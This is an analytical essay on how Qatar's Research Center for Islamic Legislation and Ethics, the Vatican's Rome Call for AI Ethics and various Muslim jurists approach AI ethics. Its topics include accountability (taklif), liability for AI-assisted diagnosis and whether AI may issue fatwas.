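# CILE's place in religious engagement with AI ethics worldwide

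## What CILE is and what its scholars argue about AI

The Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) is a university research centre in Doha, Qatar, that applies Islamic ethics to present-day questions in medicine, migration, the environment and, for some years now, artificial intelligence. It belongs to the College of Islamic Studies at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), a member of the state-backed Qatar Foundation. The Vatican has issued a statement of AI principles for others to sign, and individual Muslim scholars have ruled on what believers may do with the technology. CILE's staff, by contrast, mostly write, teach and run conferences. Their conclusions are not binding, and they do not speak for any church or government.

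CILE remains close to the Qatari state, though. Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, who chairs Qatar Foundation, attended the centre's launch on 15 January 2012. The notice on her website, *Qatar Foundation launches new Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics* (2012), lists the well-known jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi among the guests. Qatar's research council also funded *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models on classical Islamic scholarship and included CILE's head on its team.

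A few Arabic terms recur below. *Fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence, the human work of deriving practical rulings from the Qur'an and the Sunna (the example of the Prophet Muhammad). Jurists disagree, and the classical books record minority opinions alongside the majority one. A *fatwa* is a non-binding opinion on a religious question, and a *mufti* is a scholar qualified to give it. The *maqāṣid* are the higher purposes of Islamic law, such as protecting life, intellect and property. CILE names them, along with the Qur'an and Sunna, as the guide for its programme of "reform and renewal". *Taklīf* is the religious and moral accountability of a person who can understand and choose, and such a person is called *mukallaf*.

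### How the centre came to AI

CILE began its work on AI with a seminar, "Artificial Intelligence: Theoretical Foundations, Applications and Governing Policies", held with two of HBKU's technical departments on 18 and 19 May 2021. (One CILE notice dates the seminar to May 2020, but the centre's event record and a photo gallery dated 25 May 2021 both support 2021.) In the announcement, *International Seminar "Artificial Intelligence"* (2021), CILE said the seminar was meant to teach specialists in Islamic ethics enough about AI to do research on it, and "eventually" to develop an Islamic ethical discourse. Part of the programme covered the technology and the moral dilemmas practitioners face. The rest reviewed existing ethical guidelines from companies such as Google and Microsoft, the European Union, China, the United States and Qatar. Most of the fifteen listed speakers were engineers or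 computer scientists.

Teaching had started a little earlier. Mohammed Ghaly, now CILE's head, became founding coordinator of HBKU's master's degree in Applied Islamic Ethics in September 2019, according to WISH's *AI and Healthcare Ethics* (2024). Samer Rashwani, whose argument about embedded values comes up below, teaches on the degree.

Both men presented their views in September 2024 at an online winter school that CILE ran with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. The Cambridge speakers made their own political criticisms, which should not be taken as CILE's position. According to CILE's (2024) summary of the sessions, Eleanor Drage criticised the "placelessness" of AI legislation, meaning that lawmakers write as if culture and geography made no difference. Kerry McInerney compared the data practices of large technology companies with colonial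 rule. Reham Hosny described how authoritarian governments in the Arab world use AI for surveillance and censorship, and how activists use the same tools against them. From the Doha side, Mutaz al-Khatib spoke about AI muftis.

Hosny's topic is awkward for a centre funded by a Gulf state. Ghaly, by contrast, worried mostly about "profit-driven tech giants" in *AI-enabled healthcare ethics* (2024), an interview with the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula, and mentioned governments only to say that they sometimes cut ethics budgets.

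The centre has kept inviting outside speakers. The agenda for Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *Seminal Texts in AI Ethics* (2025), a one-day CILE seminar, consists of four books, none of them about Islam, presented by their authors. The speakers include the philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh.

### Ghaly on what a machine cannot take over

Ghaly trained at al-Azhar in Egypt and at Leiden in the Netherlands, and most of his published work is on medical ethics. At the winter school, he asked what remains of human uniqueness once machines imitate the human body and intellect (*ʿaql*).

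Some muftis have forbidden robots with human or animal bodies. Between 2002 and 2013, the website Islamweb published fatwas telling Muslim engineers not to build such robots, or else to leave off an essential part such as the head. Most classical jurists forbade statues of beings with souls, partly because people might worship them and partly because the sculptor seemed to be imitating God, who alone creates such beings. The muftis extend this ban by analogy to humanoid robots, because the robots have the same shape as the forbidden statues.

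Ghaly thinks the analogy is mistaken because robots descend from automata, machines that run through a preset sequence of movements, rather than from statues. Automata flourished in the same societies whose jurists condemned statues. Badīʿ al-Zamān al-Jazarī (d. 1206) built some in human and animal shapes, including a machine for the ritual washing before prayer. The most telling case is probably Shihāb al-Dīn al-Qarāfī (d. 1285), a jurist who upheld the ban on statues but built a moving figure himself, though he admitted he couldn't make it talk. Ghaly also points out that modern Muslim countries are full of statues and nobody worships them, so the original reason for the ban mostly no longer applies. He knows of no medieval controversy over automata, but says a firm conclusion would need a fuller search of the legal literature.

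Automata are much less help with the intellect. Al-Jazarī's figures imitated movement, and nobody took them to be reasoning. Here Ghaly relies on taklīf, and the clearest version of the argument is in a report for the World Innovation Summit for Health (WISH), another Qatar Foundation venture. In outline, Ghaly, El Akoum and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Healthcare Ethics*, reason like this:

1. Only some beings are religiously accountable. Mainstream Muslim scholars count humans, angels and jinn (unseen spirits), and leave out animals, plants and objects.
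2. Clever behaviour doesn't get a being onto that list. Scholars excluded animals even when they saw something close to human reasoning in them.
3. Accountability depends on a mental capacity that comes from God. The scholar al-Zarkashī (d. 1392) described it as an endowment, as opposed to a skill that someone acquires.
4. Engineers can reproduce some of what the intellect does, but they can't hand out the endowment.
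5. Therefore no AI system is accountable, however well it performs, and the people around it remain so.

This view bases human uniqueness on people's duties rather than their abilities. Ghaly gives the example of a robot imam, which might have the Qur'an memorised and recite it better than most human imams but still couldn't lead the prayer, because prayer is a duty of living humans. The view has an advantage over most defences of human uniqueness because it doesn't need revising each time a machine gets better at something.

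He reasons similarly about jobs. On his reading of Muslim theologians, jurists and philosophers, work is good for people in itself, so a policy that left everyone rich and idle while machines did the work would be wrong. He sees no religious bar to AI in the workplace as such, but holds that low-skilled workers who lose their jobs to it have a claim to financial protection and meaningful work.

The problem with the taklīf argument is that al-Zarkashī's premise settles the question in advance. If the difference lies in a gift from God that need not show up in behaviour, nothing a machine did could count as evidence either way. Readers who don't share the theology have no reason to accept this premise. Even a believer might ask why God couldn't give a machine an intellect, a question Alan Turing put to theologians in 1950.

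Ghaly could answer that he is describing who must account to God, not which things can think. He also argues, without relying on theology, that punishing a machine achieves nothing, so blaming it lets somebody else avoid responsibility. "It's not like we can suspend the AI for two months", he told the editor in The Muslim News' *AI & Healthcare Ethics*. That seems right for present systems, but it is a practical point about sanctions and wouldn't show that no machine could ever be a moral agent.

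The argument also doesn't settle whether people could owe anything to an AI system. Animals aren't mukallaf, yet many jurists oblige owners to feed and care for them. Ghaly distinguishes machines from animals by ensoulment, God's breathing of the soul into a creature, which he discussed in a 2023 talk, *Islamic Ethical Discourse on AI*. He counts machines as tools because, unlike animals, they have no souls. He seems not fully comfortable with this. In The Peninsula's *Qatar Foundation experts explore the role of AI in Islam* (2025), he put AI at the bottom of the moral order with inanimate objects, but observed that AI can outperform people and called its moral standing "a big question" that religions still need to think about.

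Ghaly and colleagues also write in the WISH report that Muslim scholars consider the idea of superintelligence as an existential threat "theologically untenable". They give this claim one sentence, with some references but no argument. The reason may be that God alone decides when humanity ends. But even someone certain of that could expect an AI disaster that kills a great many people without killing everyone, so it is a poor reason for relaxing about the risk. The claim also seems at odds with Ghaly's praise, in the 2024 Peninsula interview, for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate now best known for warning about this threat.

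### Rashwani on whose values a system carries

Unlike Ghaly, who asks what a machine is, Rashwani asks where its apparent morality comes from. CILE's short summary of his winter school talk, the source for his argument here, gives little detail. He starts by granting that AI has no consciousness in the human sense. When a system refuses a request or ranks one outcome above another, it follows instructions that reflect its designers' deliberate choices. Those choices have moral weight, so it matters which moral tradition informs them, and Rashwani would like Islamic ideas of justice, human dignity and stewardship to be among the sources. But the system bears no responsibility for applying the values it was given, so when people let it make ethical decisions, they give up their own responsibility and nobody else takes it on.

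He concludes that AI may help people reflect on a moral question but should not make the decision for them. CILE writes that he favoured "restricting AI's role in data collection and fact-checking", which in context almost certainly means restricting AI *to* those jobs.

The word "deliberate" is the weak point, because much of a modern system's behaviour comes from training rather than from values that engineers write line by line, and some of it surprises the people who trained it. Ghaly and colleagues, summarising the secular literature, even write that AI systems "function independently of their designers or developers", which is why it is hard to blame designers. If so, a system's values may not belong to anyone in particular.

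Ghaly supplied most of a decent reply in The Muslim News. People still selected the data, wrote the programs and ran the training, so they can answer for the result without having intended it, much as a manager answers for a department. This supports the claim about responsibility but creates a problem for Rashwani. The less control designers have over what a system learns, the stronger his case against delegating ethical decisions to it, but the weaker his hope of building in Islamic values at the design stage. He would need to show that designers can do this reliably, and the summary contains nothing on how.

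His dividing line is also hard to apply. Ghaly and colleagues discuss programs that help hospitals decide which patients get a ventilator when there are too few. Such a program collects data and makes a prediction, which sounds like permitted work, but someone has to decide whether it should predict survival to discharge or years of life remaining. That decision largely settles whether older patients get treated, so much of the ethical choice is made before a doctor sees the ranking.

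### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

CILE's ideas come closest to a usable rule in medicine. In The Muslim News, Ghaly gives the example of an AI system that reads an X-ray as showing cancer when the human eye sees none, and nobody can explain its reading. The doctor might accept that reading, a surgeon might remove healthy tissue, and the patient might then want compensation.

The machine can't be held responsible because it isn't mukallaf (subject to religious obligations). According to Ghaly and colleagues, the doctor is accountable both to God, who owns the body, and to the legal or professional authorities. Most of their analysis concerns the legal side and depends on a few facts about the case.

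Most jurists require the patient's consent before treatment, including when the doctor uses AI, except in emergencies or when public health is threatened. Ghaly and colleagues think the doctor should also disclose the use of an AI tool, because these tools are still new. A doctor who hides the tool's use or their inexperience with it will normally be liable.

Classical jurists called an incompetent doctor an "ignorant physician" (*ṭabīb jāhil*) and required him to pay for the injuries he caused. Ghaly told The Peninsula that this category doesn't cover doctors who rely on an AI system they can't explain, provided they understand its limitations, because the opacity belongs to the technology and no other doctor could explain it either. If two tools are about equally accurate and safe, Ghaly says the doctor should choose the more transparent one. If the opaque tool is more accurate, he leaves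 the decision to the doctor, possibly with an ethics committee, case by case.

Jurists have long disagreed about whether an inexperienced doctor who tells the patient about their inexperience is liable. Most hold an incompetent physician liable regardless. Some disagree because they see liability as a penalty for deceiving the patient, which a doctor who discloses their inexperience has not done. Ghaly leaned towards the lenient view in the interview, while the WISH report leaves the question open.

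Ghaly and colleagues say liability may move from the doctor to a licensing body, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, if that body approved the tool. If a design error or unjustified bias in the data caused the harm, liability may move to the designers or data scientists. So a doctor who disclosed the tool, knew its limits and used an approved product would probably owe the patient nothing, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the regulator or the developer.

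That is where the scheme looks weakest. Regulators seldom pay for injuries from products they approved, and Ghaly and colleagues cite no case of one doing so. Proving a design error in a system that nobody can interpret is also hard. In the Peninsula interview, Ghaly supported developer liability by citing a 2004 position of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a transnational council of jurists, and the European Union's "2022 AI Liability Directive", which was only a proposal. The WISH report has a better answer. It recommends that governments create collective liability, shared among medical teams, institutions and developers, so that compensation doesn't depend on finding one guilty person.

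Collective liability raises a problem for an ethics built on taklīf. A hospital or software company, like a machine, has no God-given intellect and so is not mukallaf. Presumably the solution is to separate legal from religious accountability, so that a company can pay damages while each doctor and programmer still answers to God for their own part. Ghaly and colleagues come close to this when they note that each member of a medical team is accountable for their own mistakes, but they don't extend the point to companies.

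A secular lawyer would recognise nearly all of this reasoning about consent, competence and defective products, but the religious premises make a visible difference on a few points. A patient can waive their own claim against a doctor but not God's, so a doctor who ends a life or needlessly removes an organ has sinned even if the patient fully agreed. Jurists disagree about whether the doctor is also legally liable. Most excuse the doctor, some don't, and a third group excuses only the organ removal. Ghaly and colleagues suggest that people could donate their medical records for training AI as a form of *ṣadaqa*, voluntary charity given in hope of God's reward, and could attach conditions forbidding uses that violate God's rights over the body.

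## The Rome Call and the case for one statement that all religions can sign

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a voluntary statement of principles that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life issued on 28 February 2020. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, signed it with senior figures from Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government. CILE's scholars write as Muslims about what Islam requires, whereas the Academy wanted a text that software companies, and later every major religion, could sign.

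The full text, available in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), is a few pages long and is divided into ethics, education and rights. It cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights three times and never mentions God. Some of its demands are fairly specific, including that people should know when they are dealing with a machine, that older people should still have access to offline services, and that risky technologies such as facial recognition need new regulation.

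The Call centers on six principles. They have a full and a short version, and a developer's duties differ somewhat between the two.

| Principle | Developer's duty, full wording | Developer's duty, short wording |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Make systems explainable "in principle" | Make systems understandable to everyone |
| Inclusion | Consider the needs of all people, so that everyone can benefit | Discriminate against no one, since all have equal dignity |
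| Responsibility | Design and deploy AI responsibly and transparently | Ensure that someone always takes responsibility for what a machine does |
| Impartiality | Neither create bias nor act on it | Build systems that neither follow nor create biases |
| Reliability | Build systems that can work reliably | The same |
| Security and privacy | Build secure systems that respect users' privacy | The same |

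The short wording on transparency would rule out most of today's leading systems, because nobody can explain a large language model to everyone. The wording with "in principle" would allow nearly all of them. The short wording on responsibility is also stricter, because it requires a person to answer for the machine. CILE's scholars conclude the same from the premise that a machine can't be accountable to God.

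The drafters call their method "algorethics", which means building ethical principles into a system from the start of its development. The RenAIssance Foundation's *AI Ethics* (2023) quotes a speech in which Father Paolo Benanti, a professor of the ethics of technology in Rome, explained the idea. He said that people need a language that turns moral values into "something computable for the machine", because algorithms work with numbers.

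Programmers can usually turn a value into a number in several ways. A bank that wants an impartial lending program could approve the same share of applicants from every group or apply one credit threshold to everybody. If the groups have different credit histories, it generally can't do both, and a programmer can't tell from the word "impartiality" which to choose. Benanti said that humans remain the true experts on values, so presumably he would leave that choice to people.

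### How other religions joined

In 2021, Pope Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation inside the Academy, and the Foundation now promotes the Call and recruits signatories. Its first big event was a ceremony at the Vatican on 10 January 2023, where Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Call. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the Council of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, was the Jewish signatory.

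Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah, the secretary general of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, almost certainly signed for the Muslims, though accounts differ. Three days before the ceremony, the RenAIssance Foundation announced that the Forum's president, Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, would sign. Abdallah instead sent a video message, and Al Mahfoudh attended on his behalf. Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023) names Al Mahfoudh as the new signatory and shows him with Paglia and Weisz after the signing. The photo caption in FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) identifies the same three men. Since Al Mahfoudh was standing in for Abdallah, it seems fair to treat the signature as the Forum's.

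The Church of England joined the Call on 30 April 2024, when Justin Welby, its leader at the time, signed it in Rome, according to Anglican Ink's *Archbishop Welby signs ‘Rome Call for AI Ethics’* (2024). That July the Academy, the Forum, Religions for Peace Japan and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate brought more than 150 people to Hiroshima. Eleven religions took part, among them Buddhism, Hinduism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith, and the Call gained sixteen new signatories.

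On the first day, Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI, which the organisers meant to become part of the Call. According to Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, users must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately, and they need a reliable way to trace where digital content came from. Its inclusion principle also requires generative AI tools to respect different "cultures, traditions, and languages", which the Call's original inclusion principle didn't mention.

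On the second day the organisers presented the *Hiroshima Appeal* (Religions for Peace Japan, 2024), which is mostly about war. It demands an immediate end to all armed conflicts, the abolition of nuclear weapons and a commitment to avoid using AI to harm or destroy life. It also warns that states might leave the use of nuclear weapons to an AI system. Taken literally, the demand about harm would rule out much military AI, which goes well beyond the six principles. The Appeal also has a religious basis that the Call lacks, the Golden Rule in its negative form: don't do to others what you wouldn't want done to yourself. The organisers issued it in the name of everyone who attended, which is weaker than a company's signature.

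### Whom the Muslim signatures represent

Abdallah bin Bayyah founded the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace in 2014 under the patronage of the UAE's foreign minister. According to the RenAIssance Foundation, more than a thousand Islamic scholars attended its launch. Bin Bayyah also chairs the UAE Fatwa Council, the country's official body for religious opinions.

In Hiroshima, Al Mahfoudh claimed that no body representing Muslims and Arabs had worked on rules for AI developers before the Forum did, according to The Star's *Involve peacemakers when developing AI, tech giants urged* (2024). He also quoted the UAE's president on responsible technology. Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican’s Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026), a state news agency report, shows the state's role just as clearly by placing the Forum's talks with the Academy within the vision of the UAE's leadership.

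Calling the Forum a representative of Muslims overstates its authority. Islam has no central authority that could sign for all Muslims, and no wider body of believers chose the Forum to act for it. Even a fatwa from the head of a national council is only an opinion, and the Fatwa Council wasn't one of the organisers of the 2023 ceremony. The signature commits only the Forum, though it also shows that a senior jurist with close ties to the Emirati state finds the six principles compatible with Islam. Weisz's signature is similarly limited, since Judaism has no central authority either.

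Muslim participation has since broadened slightly. The Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya (I.M.A.M.), a Shia organisation in the United States, joined on 20 January 2026. I.M.A.M.'s *Rome Call for AI Ethics* connects the principles to the Qur'an and the teachings of the Prophet's family, treating transparency, for example, as a matter of truthfulness.

CILE and HBKU appear not to have signed the Rome Call. RenAIssance Foundation's *Supporters* lists twenty people, none of them Qatari, and none of the five civil-society groups the foundation added most recently is Qatari. The eight universities that signed at the October 2022 summit, described in Notre Dame Tech Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, also included none from Qatar. An older entry for an organisation could still show that CILE or HBKU signed.

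### The argument for a short text, and what signing has changed

After the Hiroshima meeting, the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) cited a Pew figure in support of a shared text: 85 percent of people identify with a religious tradition. It added that leaders of all major religions had signed the Call, and concluded that the Call's platform was "representative of most people on the planet". That doesn't follow, because belonging to a religion doesn't authorise any particular leader to sign on a believer's behalf, and most believers have probably never heard of the Call. A better, more modest argument is that if clergy who disagree about God can agree on six principles, an engineer can't easily dismiss those principles as one religion's preferences.

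Father Andrea Ciucci, the Foundation's secretary general, made a more practical case in Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders* (2024). If the religions sat down to discuss theology, he said, "we will never get out of it alive", but they can all sit at the table to do something for humanity. Even getting Muslim and Jewish representatives to sit together had been difficult. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, stressed that the text does not take the point of view of any one religion. A company can sign such a text much more easily than a statement of Catholic doctrine.

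Companies are still signing the Rome Call. Qualcomm joined in June 2025, and Salesforce followed in October, as Moretti (2025) announced in *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. But the RenAIssance Foundation's recent news includes no signing by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which build the strongest public models. The Call also competes with a separate joint statement that Christian and Jewish leaders signed in Rome in October 2025, according to Christian Daily's *AI must remain under human control*.

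Critics object that the principles are too general and that nobody enforces them. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* supports this criticism. It requires organisations to make concrete commitments, promote the Call and report on their own initiatives, but mentions no audit, deadline or penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the Foundation's 2023 statement that the Call "binds its signatories to comply with its principles". An unsigned and apparently unofficial web page, *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, quotes Benanti as saying instead that the Call is "not about evaluation or compliance" but a voluntary "offer of value".

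A stronger reply is that the signatories never expected promises to be enough. The drafters wrote in 2020 that legal regulation is sometimes indispensable, and the religious leaders and experts at the 2023 ceremony declared that "voluntary regulation is insufficient for the pace and scale of technological progress". If the Call is meant to build support for laws, it should be judged by the laws it helps to bring about. But the milestones that the RenAIssance Foundation (2024) lists for 2022 and 2023 include a promotional video, the joint signing and Benanti's work with a UN advisory body.

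There is very little evidence that any signatory changed its conduct because of the Call. IBM reaffirmed its commitment after Hiroshima, but that doesn't show a change in conduct. Microsoft had published six AI principles of its own in 2018, with nearly the same names as the Call's, so it could sign in 2020 without altering its policy. The strongest possible example is probably facial recognition, which the drafters had singled out. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software in June 2020, a little over three months after signing. But its chief executive explained the decision to the US Congress as a matter of racial justice and policing, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so it's hard to see what the Call added.

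The Call has had a more visible effect among religious organisations. For example, Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) includes the Call's six principles in material for the organisation's own discussions.

### The Vatican and the AI companies since 2025

The Vatican has also written about AI at length for Catholics. In January 2025 two of its departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note arguing from Christian teaching on the human person that AI is a product of human intelligence, not another form of it. On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*, which is entirely about protecting the human person in the age of AI. He wants AI to be "disarmed", which, as Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* explains, means freeing it from the assumption that technical power brings a right to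 govern.

David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, counted about 42,300 words in the encyclical. He found that the text closely echoes established international law, as he wrote in *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times* for the Council on Foreign Relations. So a long text from one tradition can still be familiar to people outside it.

Leo has also created a commission, which includes the Academy, to coordinate the Vatican's work on AI, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV*. The Academy's current president, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, still defends the Call. He says in the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* that it "finds very strong confirmation today" because people remain responsible for deciding what is right. Rashwani, at CILE, would agree. On 16 November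 2026 the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum signed a new memorandum on AI ethics, so Abu Dhabi remains the Vatican's main Muslim partner on the subject.

AI companies have begun talking directly to religious leaders. In late March 2026, about fifteen religious thinkers met Anthropic to discuss the written principles it uses to shape its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic then widened the discussions beyond Christians. Scientific American lists Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants at a meeting in late April, but no Muslims.

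At about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to a roundtable in New York, the first in a series called the Faith-AI Covenant. The guest lists overlap so much that this may be the same meeting. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists only one clearly Muslim body among the participants, a mosque called Masjid Muhammad. The organisers planned further meetings in five cities and a final summit in Abu Dhabi.

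Joanna Shields, a former technology executive who helped convene the roundtable, wants it to lead to common norms that companies will follow. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told the Associated Press that such efforts are "at best" a distraction. CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports her view that Silicon Valley naively hoped to find universal ethical principles, learned that there are none, and is now trying religion instead. It is also unclear how the companies use the advice. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who attended one of Anthropic's March sessions, found the staff sincere but recalled "a question of what do we do with this information".

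### Whether common principles are enough

CILE and the Academy disagree about how much of each tradition a common statement can leave out. The disagreement is mostly implicit, and they seem never to have debated it in public. HBKU's language is sometimes similar to the Vatican's. Bernama's *HBKU Conference Sparks Urgent Global Dialogue On Inclusive AI Ethics Frameworks* (2025) reports that the university's September 2025 conference on AI and "diverse moral traditions" ended with a call for a unified but culturally inclusive framework.

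Under the Call's short wording on transparency, a hospital shouldn't use a system like the one in Ghaly's case, which gives an unexplained X-ray reading, but under the full wording it probably may. The Call doesn't address whether better accuracy can make up for opacity, a question Ghaly considers. It requires someone to take responsibility but doesn't specify who, whereas Ghaly and his colleagues consider each candidate in turn. The Call also has no counterpart to God's rights over the body.

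A defender of the Rome Call could fairly answer that nobody expects a few pages to settle hospital liability. Muslims who sign it can still work out the details in their own terms, and I.M.A.M. has started to do so. But I.M.A.M.'s reading of the Call gives each principle only a sentence or so, which wouldn't help a judge or a hospital much.

The shared text also leaves out the reasons. It borrows the Universal Declaration's line that human beings "are endowed with reason and conscience", which doesn't say who endowed them. Weisz said at the 2023 ceremony that intelligence doesn't make someone human and that dignity comes from a "divine spark". Ghaly would agree about intelligence but point to taklīf instead of a spark. Both could accept the borrowed line, but they would need their own reasons again for a question that the six principles don't cover, such as whether people could owe anything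 to an AI system, and there they might well disagree.

Relying on separate traditions has drawbacks too. A developer who asked for the Islamic position on a doctor's liability would get several different answers. A company with users of many faiths would also have to decide whose rules apply to whom. Ranking the problems is difficult as well, since, as Rabbi Diana Gerson said after the New York roundtable, "religious communities see priorities differently".

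The Vatican's behaviour suggests that a religion can, to some extent, both sign a shared statement and develop its own teaching. It offers the Call's six principles to everybody and an encyclical to Catholics. Muslims are in a harder position because nobody has the authority to issue an equivalent for all Muslims. If companies treat a Muslim signature on the Call as Islam's contribution to AI ethics, they will have little reason to read the detailed work of centres like CILE, which is where Islamic ethics differs from the principles Microsoft had already published in 2018.

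## Muslim scholars on AI, and whether a machine may give religious rulings

No single authority speaks for all Muslims, but several bodies give guidance on AI that many Muslims take seriously. The one with the widest membership is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists attached to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 mostly Muslim states. The academy met in Doha in May 2025, where it heard and debated research papers on AI. The resulting *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits people to develop and use AI by default, on six conditions. AI must have a lawful purpose, bring benefit and prevent harm, avoid insulting religions, protect information and rights, and threaten nobody's security. People must also use it honestly and transparently.

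These conditions are about as general as the Rome Call's principles, probably because jurists from dozens of countries had to agree on them. The Academy also recommended a study on whether AI could have legal personality. Ghaly's argument from taklīf (religious accountability) doesn't settle that question, because companies have legal personality without an intellect. The English text of the resolution contains nothing on fatwas.

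Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, a state office, has to give specific answers to questions from the public, while CILE's scholars can discuss such questions without having to tell anyone yes or no. One person wrote to the office that they often asked AI applications for rulings. Its reply, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, starts from the same permissive default and adds the legal maxim that a means takes the same ruling as its goal, but concludes that Muslims may not rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa. The office later ruled against relying on AI to interpret the Qur'an, according to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026).

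The Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation in the United States, has no state behind it and depends on persuading its readers. Its June 2026 paper, *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), uses a method called *fiqh al-muwāzanāt*, the jurisprudence of balancing. If Islamic law clearly forbids something, there is nothing to balance. Otherwise, scholars weigh benefits against harms, asking which of the maqāṣid are at stake, how the technology works in practice, where permission might lead and what is most urgent. The method is cautious because it follows the maxim that preventing harm comes before securing benefits. Unlike Ghaly's argument, which begins with what a machine is, the paper's argument depends largely on what happens when people use one, so some of its conclusions could change with the facts.

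University scholars disagree more openly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (Abdelnour, 2025) describes two of them. Shoaib Malik is tentatively open to an "iMufti" and to "techno-madhhabs" (a *madhhab* is a school of Islamic law). Yaqub Chaudhary fears that people will rely on algorithms where they should rely on God. Abdelnour wants Muslims to think more about the heart, which Islamic tradition treats as the seat of moral understanding, and about what sort of people they become by using AI. His approach is closer to an ethics of character than to Ghaly's rules for hospitals.

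Other academics test AI systems. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 38 legal texts across seven schools of law. CILE's benchmarks, described below, cover less of the disagreement between jurists.

### Why most of these scholars say no

Dar al-Ifta gives several reasons for its ruling. AI applications sometimes give wrong answers, or answers that contradict established rulings. They follow no sound method for deriving rulings and don't distinguish authoritative sources from others. They also can't adjust their answers to circumstances. On this last point, the office cites the jurist al-Qarāfī, who held that a ruling based on custom has to change when the custom does.

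These objections all concern performance, and the office says only that no *current* application matches a qualified human, so a better program could in principle overcome them. But the same ruling also says a mufti must be a legally accountable Muslim, honest, upright and capable of deriving rulings, and greater accuracy wouldn't make a program an accountable Muslim. The office doesn't say whether it would keep the ban if the performance problems were solved.

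In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, puts more emphasis on accountability. He accepts using AI to find texts, summarise scholars' positions, translate, and help people word a question before they take it to a scholar. But he argues that AI "does not bear the responsibility of a mufti" and responds to a prompt without understanding the person who wrote it. His examples come from marriage. Someone who reads that their divorce has taken effect may act on it immediately, even though the couple might have needed mediation more than a ruling.

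AbuTaleb and colleagues make a similar distinction using two legal categories. *Iftāʾ* means issuing a fatwa, which requires judgment about a particular person's situation. *Naql* means passing on a settled ruling, which even a child can do by reading aloud from a book. They allow AI to perform *naql* but forbid it to perform *iftāʾ*. Scholars may use AI for research, and teachers may use it for established rulings if qualified people regularly review the content and the system sends personal questions to a scholar.

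They also answer the objection that human scholars are "programmed" too, by their teachers and their culture. They reply that a scholar forms an intention, can explain how they reached a ruling, and is liable for it before God and the community. A language model has no author who can answer for its reasoning. This seems a better argument than one based on the God-given intellect, because a reader can accept it without any theory of what minds are made of.

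The two categories are hard to keep apart in a conversation, though. A woman with diabetes might ask whether ill people have to fast in Ramadan, and the program can relay the general rule that illness may excuse them. She will then ask whether her own illness counts, and at that point the program should refer her to a scholar. Yet AbuTaleb and colleagues list tailoring answers to a user's legal school, location and level of knowledge among the main benefits of AI. A program becomes less like a child reading from a book as it tailors its answers more.

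Mutaz al-Khatib, who teaches the methods and history of Islamic ethics at the same college as Ghaly, made trust the theme of his 2024 talk on AI muftis. According to CILE, he accepted that AI could make fatwas quicker and easier to get. He worried that people would lose their personal connection with the mufti, that nobody could see how an algorithm reached its decision, that the data might be biased, and that muftis would feel less responsible for their rulings. He presumably thinks that most people can't check a ruling themselves, so they have to trust the learning and character of whoever gives it.

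Al-Khatib proposed four safeguards: human oversight, transparent algorithms, correction of biased data, and keeping the human parts of the process. He would let AI help spread rulings but not replace a trained mufti's judgment. Oversight could remove much of the benefit, because people would still have to wait for a mufti to approve every answer. Transparency is harder to achieve, since even the developers of a large language model can't fully explain its answers. A system could show the passages it used so that a mufti could check them, but this wouldn't explain why it selected those passages.

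### The case for letting machines answer

The best argument for wider use is the shortage of qualified scholars that AbuTaleb and colleagues describe. They put the world's Muslim population at about 1.9 billion and say the shortage is especially serious where Muslims are a minority. For many people there, they write, the practical alternative to an AI's answer is no guidance at all.

Figures from Egypt's Dar al-Ifta support this. In June 2022 it launched FatwaPro, an app that lets Muslims abroad send questions to the office. Its *E-Fatwa in the AI Age* reports 6,740 fatwas since then, about half of them in 2024, and up to fifteen inquiries a day. Most users are in the United States, Southeast Asia, the United Kingdom and the Gulf. More than sixty percent of recent questions were about family matters, the area where Ayyad thinks a wrong answer does the most damage. The app shows that there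 is demand, but even fifteen questions a day is very few for all those countries.

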